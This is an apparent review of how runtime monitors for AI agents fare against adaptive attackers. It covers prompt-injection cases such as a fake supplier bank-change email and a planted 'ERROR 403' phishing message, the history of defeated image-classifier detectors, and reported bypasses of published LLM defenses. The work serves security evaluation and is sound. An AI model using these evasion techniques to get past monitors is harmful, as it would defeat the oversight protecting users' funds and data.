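# Evaluating runtime agent monitors against adaptive adversaries

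## Runtime monitors, fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A runtime monitor inspects an AI agent's inputs, outputs or actions as the agent runs, and can allow, block or flag them. Companies add monitors because agents act quickly, largely on their own, and on material that strangers may have written. A monitor's effectiveness depends on how well it stops attackers who study it and write new attacks to get past it. Most published tests don't include such attackers. Testers instead run a list of known attacks and report that only a small number get through.

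### Agents and planted instructions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It describes an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes each output (for example, by calling a function the model selected) and feeds the result into the next prompt. The functions are the agent's tools. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) lists web browsers, code interpreters, file systems and payment interfaces among them. Chu also points out that filtering the text going in and out covers a model that takes one input and returns one output, but not a system that keeps a memory, plans over many steps and spends money.

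Builders of agents worry most about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads to make it act for the attacker. An agent that summarises an email reads it in the same stream of text as its user's request, so whoever wrote the email can put a request there too. Early attempts were crude commands, such as a line added to a Wikipedia page. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a more recent attack, which outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It resembles a routine office email, referring to last Thursday's meeting and listing some chores connected with a restructuring. Among these details, it mentions that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing. A filter could recognise it only if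 it could check that the compliance system was bogus, and OpenAI holds that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss attacks of this quality.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the database command before any outside text could enter it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that this solution does not carry over to prompt injection because English, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates code from data. They also argue that once an agent has tools, injection becomes a problem of authorization. The harm comes from an action, such as making a transfer or deleting a record, and somebody has to decide whether the agent may take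 it.

### Where a monitor sits and how it decides

A monitor can screen inputs, such as emails and web pages, before the model reads them, or it can screen what the model writes. It can also check tool calls, either inside the agent's own program or at a gateway, a separate service that the calls pass through. At the lowest level, a monitor can run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and record the files that a program opens and the connections it makes. Every position leaves some actions unchecked. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares these positions and finds a trade-off between coverage and content. A gateway receives the full content of each tool request, but only for requests that pass through it. Kernel monitoring covers nearly everything the agent's processes do but doesn't record content, so it might show a connection to a bank but not who is to receive the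 money.

Monitors also differ in how they reach a decision. A learned monitor uses a trained model, either a classifier or a language model acting as judge. LlamaFirewall, a current example, includes a detector for attempts to override a model's safeguards and a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal. A rule-enforcing monitor uses ordinary code to apply a fixed policy. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit does this for every tool call, and the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer.

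The distinction between rule-based and learned monitors is not always clear in practice. Progent, a research system, checks tool names and arguments against symbolic rules, but a language model can write those rules. It matters which part is learned, because a language model that screens for injections can itself fall for one, as Narisetty and colleagues note. The essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* gives a more general reason for caution: language model training aims at the average case, while security depends on extreme cases.

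### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a small company gives an assistant access to its mailbox and to a payment tool, which takes a payee, an account number, an amount and a reference. A monitor screens every payment before it is sent. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay last week's invoices. The assistant searches the mailbox, opens a message from a paper supplier, finds that the company owes £1,240, payable to an account ending in 4417, and calls the payment tool with those values.

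A learned monitor would use the bookkeeper's request, the email and the proposed payment to compute a score for how suspicious the payment is. The score would fall below the threshold, so the payment would go out. A rule-enforcing monitor would find the account on the company's list of approved suppliers, check the amount against a ceiling of perhaps £5,000, and also let the payment through.

Now an attacker writes to the same mailbox in the supplier's name. The message thanks the company for its custom, explains that the supplier has moved to a new bank, and adds that automated payment systems should settle the open balance to an account ending in 9052. The assistant treats this as part of its task and proposes the payment. For the learned monitor this is a hard case, since real suppliers do change banks and do send such emails. A clumsy version of the message may push the score over the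 threshold; a better version may not, and the attacker can keep improving it. The rule-enforcing monitor blocks the payment because the account is not on the list, and no choice of words will alter that. The attacker then needs another plan, such as getting the account onto the list, or finding a payment that satisfies the rules and does harm anyway. (The rule has its price. On the day the supplier really does change banks, the monitor will block an honest invoice.)

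### Counting successes and mistakes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, here a payment to the account ending in 9052. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the monitor misses, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose the company tests 200 injected emails. The assistant ignores 120 of them and proposes the attacker's payment for the other 80. The monitor blocks 72 of those payments and misses 8, so its false negative rate is 10% (8 of 80) and the ASR is 4% (8 of 200). If the monitor also blocks 10 of 500 legitimate payments, its false positive rate is 2%.

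The 4% is due mostly to the assistant rather than the monitor. With an assistant that proposed all 200 payments, the same monitor with the same 10% miss rate would let 20 through. The false positive rate also needs reporting, because a monitor that blocks every payment never misses an attack but reduces the assistant's utility, the share of legitimate tasks it still completes, to zero.

A detector can score well on a summary metric and still miss many attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, an injection detector with a perfect AUC on standard benchmarks. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless text. On another set of injections, Attention Tracker missed 69%. An attack that only added separator tokens, which mark breaks in the text, raised the miss rate to 100%.

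Any such figure also depends on the attacker's knowledge and access. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one made with little or no knowledge beyond the ability to query it. They call attacks made with partial knowledge gray-box. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker receives the model's numerical scores or only its final output. In the invoice case, a white-box attacker can use the learned monitor's weights to compute which changes of wording lower the suspicion score, while a black-box attacker has to send an email and see whether the money arrives.

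Both white-box and black-box attackers may or may not adapt. The NIST definition counts adaptive attacks as white-box, since adapting to a defense suggests knowing about it. But a black-box attacker who rewrites the email after every failure is also adapting, while someone who has the weights but only replays last year's emails is not. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents an automated black-box attacker that does not know which defenses are in place and revises its injections after reading transcripts of failed attempts.

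### The average attack and the best attack

A fixed test uses attacks chosen before the monitor was built, or without regard to it. Take n scenarios, each a legitimate task paired with an attacker's goal, and a list of m attacks a₁, …, aₘ. Let w(i, a) equal 1 if attack a reaches the goal in scenario i with the monitor in place, and 0 if it fails. The fixed test reports the average over the whole grid:

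F = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ w(i, aⱼ)

In an adaptive test the monitor comes first. The attacker then gets a budget of k attempts in each scenario and can let every attempt depend on how the earlier ones went. Write Tᵢ(k) for the attacks tried in scenario i. The result is

A(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ max { w(i, a) : a in Tᵢ(k) }

F is the average success rate of the attacks on a list, and A(k) is the share of scenarios in which the best attack found within the budget succeeds. Damianakis and Psounis call A(k) ASR@k. Taking the maximum is right because a thief who fails 49 times and succeeds once still gets the money.

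Suppose the company has 100 invoice scenarios and 50 prepared emails, and in every scenario exactly one of the 50 gets past the monitor. Then F is 100 successes out of 5,000 trials, or 2%. An attacker who is allowed to try all 50 succeeds in every scenario, so A(50) is 100%. Both figures summarise the same results, with no new attacks added. If the vendor then retrains the monitor until it catches all 50 emails, F drops to zero, but A(k) may hardly change, because the attacker isn't limited to the list and can write new emails.

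Repetition alone accounts for part of the gap. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or about 87% for p = 2% and k = 100. Real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, under an adaptive attacker, whose success rate was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would be roughly 38% at ten and over 99% at a hundred. The actual rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others and further attempts on them rarely succeed. Even so, a reader shown only the 4.7% would badly underestimate the system's vulnerability to repeated attacks.

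The rest of the gap comes from search, where the attacker keeps trying new attacks until one works. In one of Damianakis and Psounis's scenarios, a user asks an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the attacker wants the colleague to receive a phishing link. The seventh attempt worked. It placed a fake status message in the article's page, beginning "ERROR 403: summary blocked" and giving the link as the fallback. Across the 949 scenarios of AgentDojo, a widely used injection benchmark, the standard fixed template succeeded against the open model Qwen3.6-35B in 10.4%, while their adaptive attacker, allowed several hundred attempts per scenario, succeeded in more than 70%. The model had no monitor in those tests, but learned monitors show the same pattern. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini.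 PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% succeed once the attacks adapted. Nasr and colleagues got past most of twelve published defenses more than 90% of the time.

A wide gap is common, but it has to be measured in each case. The fixed template succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 in 4.1% of a smaller set of 97 scenarios, and none of four adaptive attackers exceeded 6.2%. A monitor's design can also prevent a gap. If the invoice monitor pays only accounts on a list that the attacker cannot change, the best email is no more likely than the average one to get money sent to a new account. A(k) is only a lower bound on the true risk, since a better attacker or a larger k can raise it.

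Fixed tests have lost value for another reason. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that by mid-2025 the fixed attacks no longer succeeded on the leading models. A monitor that did nothing would therefore score very well on those attacks if it were tested with a recent enough model. Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against injection, claims robustness only to fixed attacks and calls robustness to adaptive ones an open question.

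### Security theater

The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security (*Beyond Security Theater*, 2009). The term dates to his book *Beyond Fear* (2003), according to the short word history *Security Theater*. His examples include guards who check photo ID in office lobbies and the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 2001. He also criticizes governments for fitting their measures to the last attack. They screen shoes because someone hid a bomb in a shoe, and the next attacker hides it elsewhere. A monitor trained and tested on last year's injections has the same weakness. Anthropic makes this point about its own evaluations in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as quoted by Damianakis and Psounis: "Fixed datasets of known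 attacks can provide a false sense of security".

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defends one form of security theater, the electronic ankle tags that hospitals put on newborn babies. Abductions are so rare that the tags hardly change the risk, but they calm parents who feel less safe than they are, which brings the feeling closer to the reality. That defense is hard to extend to the invoice assistant, because a company that trusts its monitor too much will raise the payment ceiling and stop reading the log, which increases its actual risk.

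A monitor is security theater if the same adaptive attacker, with the same budget, succeeds about as often with the monitor as without it, while the people relying on it believe otherwise. A high adaptive ASR does not prove that a monitor is theater. PIGuard's 28.0% could be a large improvement or none at all, depending on how often the same attacks succeed against the agent without the monitor. A monitor that an expert can beat in 300 attempts may also be worth having against a thief who gives up after three emails, as long as nobody presents it as a defense against the expert.

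## How defenses for image classifiers were broken, 2017–2020

Researchers defending image classifiers encountered the gap between fixed and adaptive tests years before companies had agents to monitor. From 2017 to 2020, they published many defenses with good test results, and a small group of other researchers broke nearly every one they examined. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed were ineffective. Some of these were detectors, which inspected a classifier's inputs and rejected suspicious ones, much as a runtime monitor does for an agent.

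### Adversarial examples and gradient descent

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck", and outputs the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is an image x′ that looks like a natural image x but that the classifier labels incorrectly. To define "looks like", researchers limit the distance between the two images. One common limit, written ε, caps the change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual cap is 8/255, which means that each red, green or blue value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

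An attacker with white-box access picks a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and then changes the image step by step to increase it:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here y is the correct class. The gradient ∇L shows, for every colour value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), moves each value a small step α in that direction, and Proj pulls back any value that has gone past the cap. After about a hundred steps, the classifier's answer has usually changed. Another attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest change that produces the answer the attacker wants. It minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ falls as the classifier moves toward that answer and c sets the balance between the two terms. The final distance ‖x′ − x‖ is the distortion,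 which a good defense should increase.

The attacker's skill goes into choosing the loss. If a detector guards the classifier, the loss has to reward getting past the detector as well. Nasr and colleagues recall that cheap algorithms of this kind broke image defenses far more effectively than any person could by hand, once somebody had written the right code. (With language models, they found in 2025, human experts still routinely beat the algorithms.)

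### Ten detectors

Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject the examples instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, collected ten such detectors from seven papers. These detectors are the closest precursors of today's learned monitors.

Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against three attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and attacks the classifier and the detector at once. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.

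Grosse and colleagues built one of the ten detectors for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They generated adversarial examples against an ordinary digit classifier, then trained a new network on these and the natural digits, with "adversarial" as an eleventh label. The new network caught 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacks, which were aimed at the unprotected classifier. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the new network, looking for images that it would label as a wrong digit instead of "adversarial". The attack succeeded every time. Mean distortion was 2.26, about 10% more than the 2.05 for the unprotected classifier. (If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning four pixels from black to white gives a distortion of 2.)

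Gong and colleagues kept the classifier and the detector separate, as most builders of agent monitors do. To attack both with one loss, Carlini and Wagner added an eleventh class to the classifier's ten and gave it the score

(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

where Z(x)ⱼ is the classifier's score for digit j, and D(x) is the detector's score, positive when the detector rejects the image. When D(x) is positive, the eleventh class outscores every digit; when it is negative, the best digit wins. So any image that this combined function labels as a wrong digit has fooled the classifier and passed the detector. This attack also succeeded every time, at a mean distortion of 2.31.

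Keeping the parameters secret hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of the Grosse detector on each half, and gave the attacker only one copy. Images made to fool that copy fooled the other 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same procedure against unprotected networks.

Another detector relied on a real but accidental difference between natural and adversarial digits. MNIST digits are centered in the image, so the border pixels are almost always black, but the attacks of the time altered those pixels too. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame.

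The detector that held up best ran the network thirty times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the eleventh-class method, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They investigated the failure rather than reporting a fairly strong defense, and found that the size of their loss varied too much for gradient descent to work. They replaced it with a loss that pushed many fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, toward the same wrong answer. That attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST it needed a distortion of 3.68, close to what people can notice, while on CIFAR-10 the distortion grew fivefold but remained invisible.

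Of the ten detectors, five made the classifier no more robust against a perfect-knowledge attacker, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images. The least effective detectors used a second neural network for detection. Carlini and Wagner found this unsurprising, since an attack that can fool one network can be extended to fool two.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 gradient attacks had become a standard test, and a new group of defenses seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They kept the gradient from pointing in a useful direction, so gradient descent failed to find adversarial examples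 that still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

Some defenses had shattered gradients, meaning gradients that are missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and undefined where a digit flips. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding unchanged when computing the classifier's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a method they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Accuracy under attack fell to 0%, from the 50% reported in the paper that introduced the encoding.

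Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. Xie and colleagues resized each image at random and padded it with zeros before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was unreliable for the next. They dismissed an attack that covered many more of the random choices as "computationally impossible", and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

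Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defense passes the image through a very long chain of computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to "purify" each image before classification, and argues that the resulting chain is too long to attack from end to end. BPDA bypassed the chain and cut accuracy from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, a similar design for handwritten digits, was the one defense that was only partly broken, with the attack succeeding 45% of the time.

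Both surviving defenses were forms of adversarial training. In its basic form, the developer runs PGD against the network throughout training and trains the network to classify the resulting images correctly. A network trained this way by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a cap of about 8/255. A variant kept 15% at half that cap, close to the 16% its developers had claimed. These are modest results, given that an ordinary network gets about 95% of unattacked images right. Unlike the developers of the broken defenses, the developers of these two had attacked them properly and reported the accuracy that remained.

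Adding a flawed defense to adversarial training could make a network less robust. The new attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training from the advertised 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The network had trained on attacks weakened by the encoding, so it never learned to resist strong ones.

Athalye and colleagues advised researchers to test every new defense with adaptive attacks and to score each image by whichever of several attacks works best on it, which is the same maximum used in A(k).

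### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

Researchers proposing defenses increasingly followed the advice to test against adaptive attacks, at least in form. Almost none did in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the newer defenses were sound by attacking thirteen from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech. The attacks succeeded against all thirteen, although ten had come with adaptive tests of some kind. Several defenses lost all their accuracy under attack, while others lost only the accuracy they had supposedly added. Accuracy with Mixup Inference, for example, fell from roughly 57% to 43.9%, about the same as the underlying network without it. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results.

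Two of the detectors show how a serious adaptive test can still miss. *The Odds Are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues (2019), starts from the observation that adversarial examples tolerate random noise less well than natural images do. The detector computes the classifier's lead, which is the gap between the score of the winning class y and that of another class i. It then adds random noise δ many times and measures how far the lead drops on average:

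drop = [z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ] − E[z(x + δ)ᵧ − z(x + δ)ᵢ]

where z(x) is the list of class scores. If the drop exceeds a threshold for any other class, the detector rejects the image.

Suppose noise cuts a natural photograph's lead from 10 to 9, and the detector rejects any image whose lead drops by more than 3. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score for as long as it runs, so noise might cut its image's lead from 40 to 20, and the detector rejects the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops as soon as the answer changes, which leaves a lead near 0. Noise then changes the answer back, the average lead falls to perhaps −6, and the detector rejects this image too. Roth and colleagues tried to adapt the attack by combining PGD with EOT so that the wrong answer would survive noise. But the attack still aimed for the largest possible lead, and an abnormally large lead was one reason the drop was large.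 Their paper reports a detection rate of 71.4%.

To evade the detector, an image's top class score had to lead the others by an ordinary margin and show ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues took a natural photograph xₜ from another class and searched for an image x′ that minimised ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖², so that its ten class scores, z(x′), would match the photograph's. The detector caught 17% of these images, and a version that used ten kinds of noise and more compute caught 10%. When they applied expectation over transformation (EOT) to this new objective, the detector caught none, so it flagged attacks less often than natural photographs.

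*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Hu and colleagues (2019), proposes a defense that applies two tests to every image. Random noise must not change the classifier's output much, and a gradient attack must be able to change it within a limited number of steps. Natural images tend to pass both tests because they withstand random noise but lie close to a class boundary that a gradient attack can find. Standard adversarial examples tend to fail one or the other.

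Hu and colleagues wrote an adaptive attack whose loss had four terms, one for fooling the classifier, one for resisting noise, and two for staying near a boundary. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term far outweighed the rest, in which case the attack would have done little to evade the detector. They also noticed that attacks using two standard losses, which normally give similar results, had success rates of 8.5% and over 32% in Hu and colleagues' paper. The difference came from the code, whose version of PGD left out the sign operation, so the steps shrank almost to nothing whenever the classifier was confident.

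Their own attack used a binary search instead of a combined loss. They made an adversarial example x′ that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, then searched along the straight line between it and the original image x. Points near x′ withstand noise but lie too far from the boundary, while points just past the boundary are close enough to it but don't withstand noise. Often a point in between meets both demands, and the binary search finds it. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, with no detections, and to under 1% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

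### Can the testing be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since each of their thirteen had required some thought about the particular defense. Others were already trying to automate attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presented AutoAttack, a set of four fixed attacks that testers can run without adjusting anything. Two are improved forms of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these uses a loss that stays the same when every class score is multiplied by a constant. Multiplying the scores doesn't change the network's answers, but with the usual loss it can make the gradient round to zero, so that a weak network looks robust. The third attack searches for the smallest successful change to the image, and the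 fourth searches at random without using gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than fifty models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower accuracy than the papers had reported, and the difference was more than 10% for 13 models. They offered it as a minimal test for new defenses and said it was not the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues noted that AutoAttack had only partly succeeded on two defenses that they broke completely, and that it did not apply directly to detectors.

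Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) introduced Adaptive AutoAttack in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. The tool builds an attack for each defense from parts that experts had used before: attack algorithms and their settings, loss functions, and changes to the network such as deleting a layer or applying BPDA. They tested it on 24 defenses. For five top models based on adversarial training, its results were within a tenth of a percentage point of AutoAttack's. For ten of the 24, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

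The search's largest gain over AutoAttack was against a detector that kept 77.64% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 26.87% under the search. The detector's creators had reached 31.6% with hand-designed attacks. Raising the normal time limit to thirty seconds per image for each attack also cut one defense's accuracy from 63.56% to 17.70%. The search reduced the Hu detector's accuracy to 3.07%, close to the 0% that Tramèr and colleagues had achieved by hand. So a standard automated attack was a good guide to the robustness of one well-studied family of defenses, but could greatly overestimate that of a new design. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that inventing a new kind of attack still took an expert.

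Language models have since taken over some of the expert's work. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the paper and code for a defense and asked them to produce images that broke it. In March 2025 the best agent succeeded against 21% of 51 real implementations. The version of *AutoAdvExBench* published later that year reports 37% for a group of agents working together, and 87% for simplified defenses written as exercises. Those models are well behind today's, so current figures are probably higher. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented algorithms for attacking language models. These algorithms outperformed more than thirty existing methods, and the paper proposes that testing a defense should include at least this kind of automated research. The claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks was fair for the tools of 2020, but it looks much weaker for tools that can read a defense's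 code and form their own ideas about it.

### Image robustness in 2026

Progress since then has come mainly from adversarial training, the approach that survived in 2018. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate of its accuracy under any attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews 98 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models, the newest from 2024. One of the strongest classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, at practically the same cap at which Madry's network had kept 47%. It is about six percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the best undefended classifier, which gets 99.5% right. For roughly 18% of all test images, changes that people can barely see still turn its right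 answer into a wrong one. On ImageNet, with a cap half as large, thirty defended models average 46.69% under attack.

### Why the authors' own tests missed the attacks

Many of the false results came from testing defenses against weak attacks. One of the 2017 detectors caught 99% of attacks made with two simple methods. It caught only 81% of attacks made with the stronger Carlini–Wagner method, even though these were not designed to evade it, and it wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. One of the thirteen 2020 defenses, a group of networks trained to make different predictions, kept 48% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to zero without needing any insight into the defense. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. Repeating a different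 published attack a few times eliminated the remaining accuracy.

Other researchers tested their defenses with an adaptive attack borrowed from earlier work. ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from those that remain. The ME-Net paper tested this defense with BPDA, which had broken similar defenses, but didn't average over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over them, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. An attack designed for another defense is a fixed test, however sophisticated it was when new. Tramèr and colleagues add that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but still isn't robust.

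The hardest mistake to spot is an attack objective that can keep improving without bringing the attack closer to success. Yin and colleagues (2020) trained a separate detector for each class. The classifier first predicts a class, and then that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. Their adaptive attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes, even if the classifier had predicted a different class. The attack could therefore use much of the permitted change to the image to raise a score that did not affect the decision. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, made the classifier predict it, and raised only that class's detector score. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. They had expected this defense to hold because Yin and colleagues seemed to have done everything right.

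## How defenses for language models and agents fared under adaptive attack

Most researchers who built defenses for language models went back to fixed tests. Some used published lists of attacks, and others ran a general attack program from earlier work without adapting it. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues judged this practice worse than the testing of image defenses ten years earlier. They and others have since attacked more than a dozen of these language model defenses, and most of the defenses did little to stop an attacker who had studied them.

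### White-box attacks on eight agent defenses

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, applied the methods of the image attacks to agents. They tested two agents, built on the small open models Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in an agent's tool responses. Half of the instructions were to take a directly harmful action, such as making a payment, and half were to steal private data.

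Three of the defenses were detectors: a classifier trained on injections, a language model that answered yes or no, and a filter on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Of the other five, one warned the agent about injections, one put delimiters around the tool's response, one repeated the user's request after the response, one paraphrased the response, and one trained the agent on injections it had resisted.

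Zhan and colleagues had white-box access and used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that adds a string of tokens to the injection and swaps them one at a time, using gradients to find swaps that are likely to make the agent call the attacker's tool. When there was also a detector to get past, they optimised the string both to trigger the tool call and to be classified as "harmless", much as Carlini and Wagner had combined a classifier and its detector in one loss. GCG usually produces gibberish, which a perplexity filter catches, so they attacked that filter with a related algorithm that builds readable text. They attacked the paraphraser by searching for a string that would become a working attack string after it was paraphrased.

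The adapted attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defense. The trained classifier flagged 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. The language-model detector's flagging rates fell from 34% and 72% to zero. Some of the attackers' success came from optimisation itself rather than from adapting to the defense. With no defense, the Llama agent followed only 9% of the plain injections, so the optimised strings were much stronger attacks to begin with. The results for the perplexity filter and the paraphraser show how much adaptation added. Strings optimised without regard to these defenses succeeded in 8% to 53% of cases, while strings optimised against them succeeded in 54% to 79%.

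An outsider rarely has the weights of both a commercial agent and its monitor, so these figures describe something close to a worst case.

### Twelve defenses in four families

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses in a study that appeared in October 2025 and later at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. Some of the defenses were against prompt injection and others were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. For each defense, they chose the attack they expected to work best. Most of the attacks did not require access to the model's weights.

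They tested eight of the twelve defenses on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, using a language model that rewrote the injection up to 800 times per scenario based on earlier results. For the other four, they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attacks that come closer to success. They tested two of these four on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content, and the other two on the benchmarks their developers had used. Because the benchmarks differ, the results can't be used to rank the defenses.

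Prompting defenses change the instructions around the untrusted text. Spotlighting uses special tokens to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, depending on the model. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, the adaptive attack succeeded in 99% of scenarios against Spotlighting and 95% against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 100% when the model had no defense. The successful injections often presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's request required, so reminding the model of that request didn't help. A third defense, RPO, optimises a protective prompt against known jailbreaks. It failed against 98% of the trained attacker's attacks and 96% of GCG's. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that beat these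 defenses and those that beat an undefended model.

Other defenses train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defense against prompt injection. Most of the successful attacks imitated instructions from the system's operator. These defenses were trained on examples largely fixed in advance, a weakness that Nasr and colleagues also point to in early adversarial training for images.

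Two defenses depend on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret string to repeat, followed by the untrusted text. If the detector doesn't repeat the string, the text has probably hijacked it, and Data Sentinel rejects the text. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The trained attacker learned to redefine the terms of the user's task rather than replace the task, and its text passed the check every time. The target model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. MELON, which compares the agent's tool calls with and without the user's request, let through 95% of attacks once the attacker knew its design.

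Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because an injection could not have changed the plan in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve defenses they tested therefore include none that rule out an attack by design.

### Four detectors

The remaining family is learned monitors. PromptGuard (part of LlamaFirewall), PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is proprietary. After each attempt, the attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score. Every column of this table except the last is for an agent running Gemini-2.5 Pro.

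| Detector | Legitimate tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success | ASR, adaptive attack, with GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

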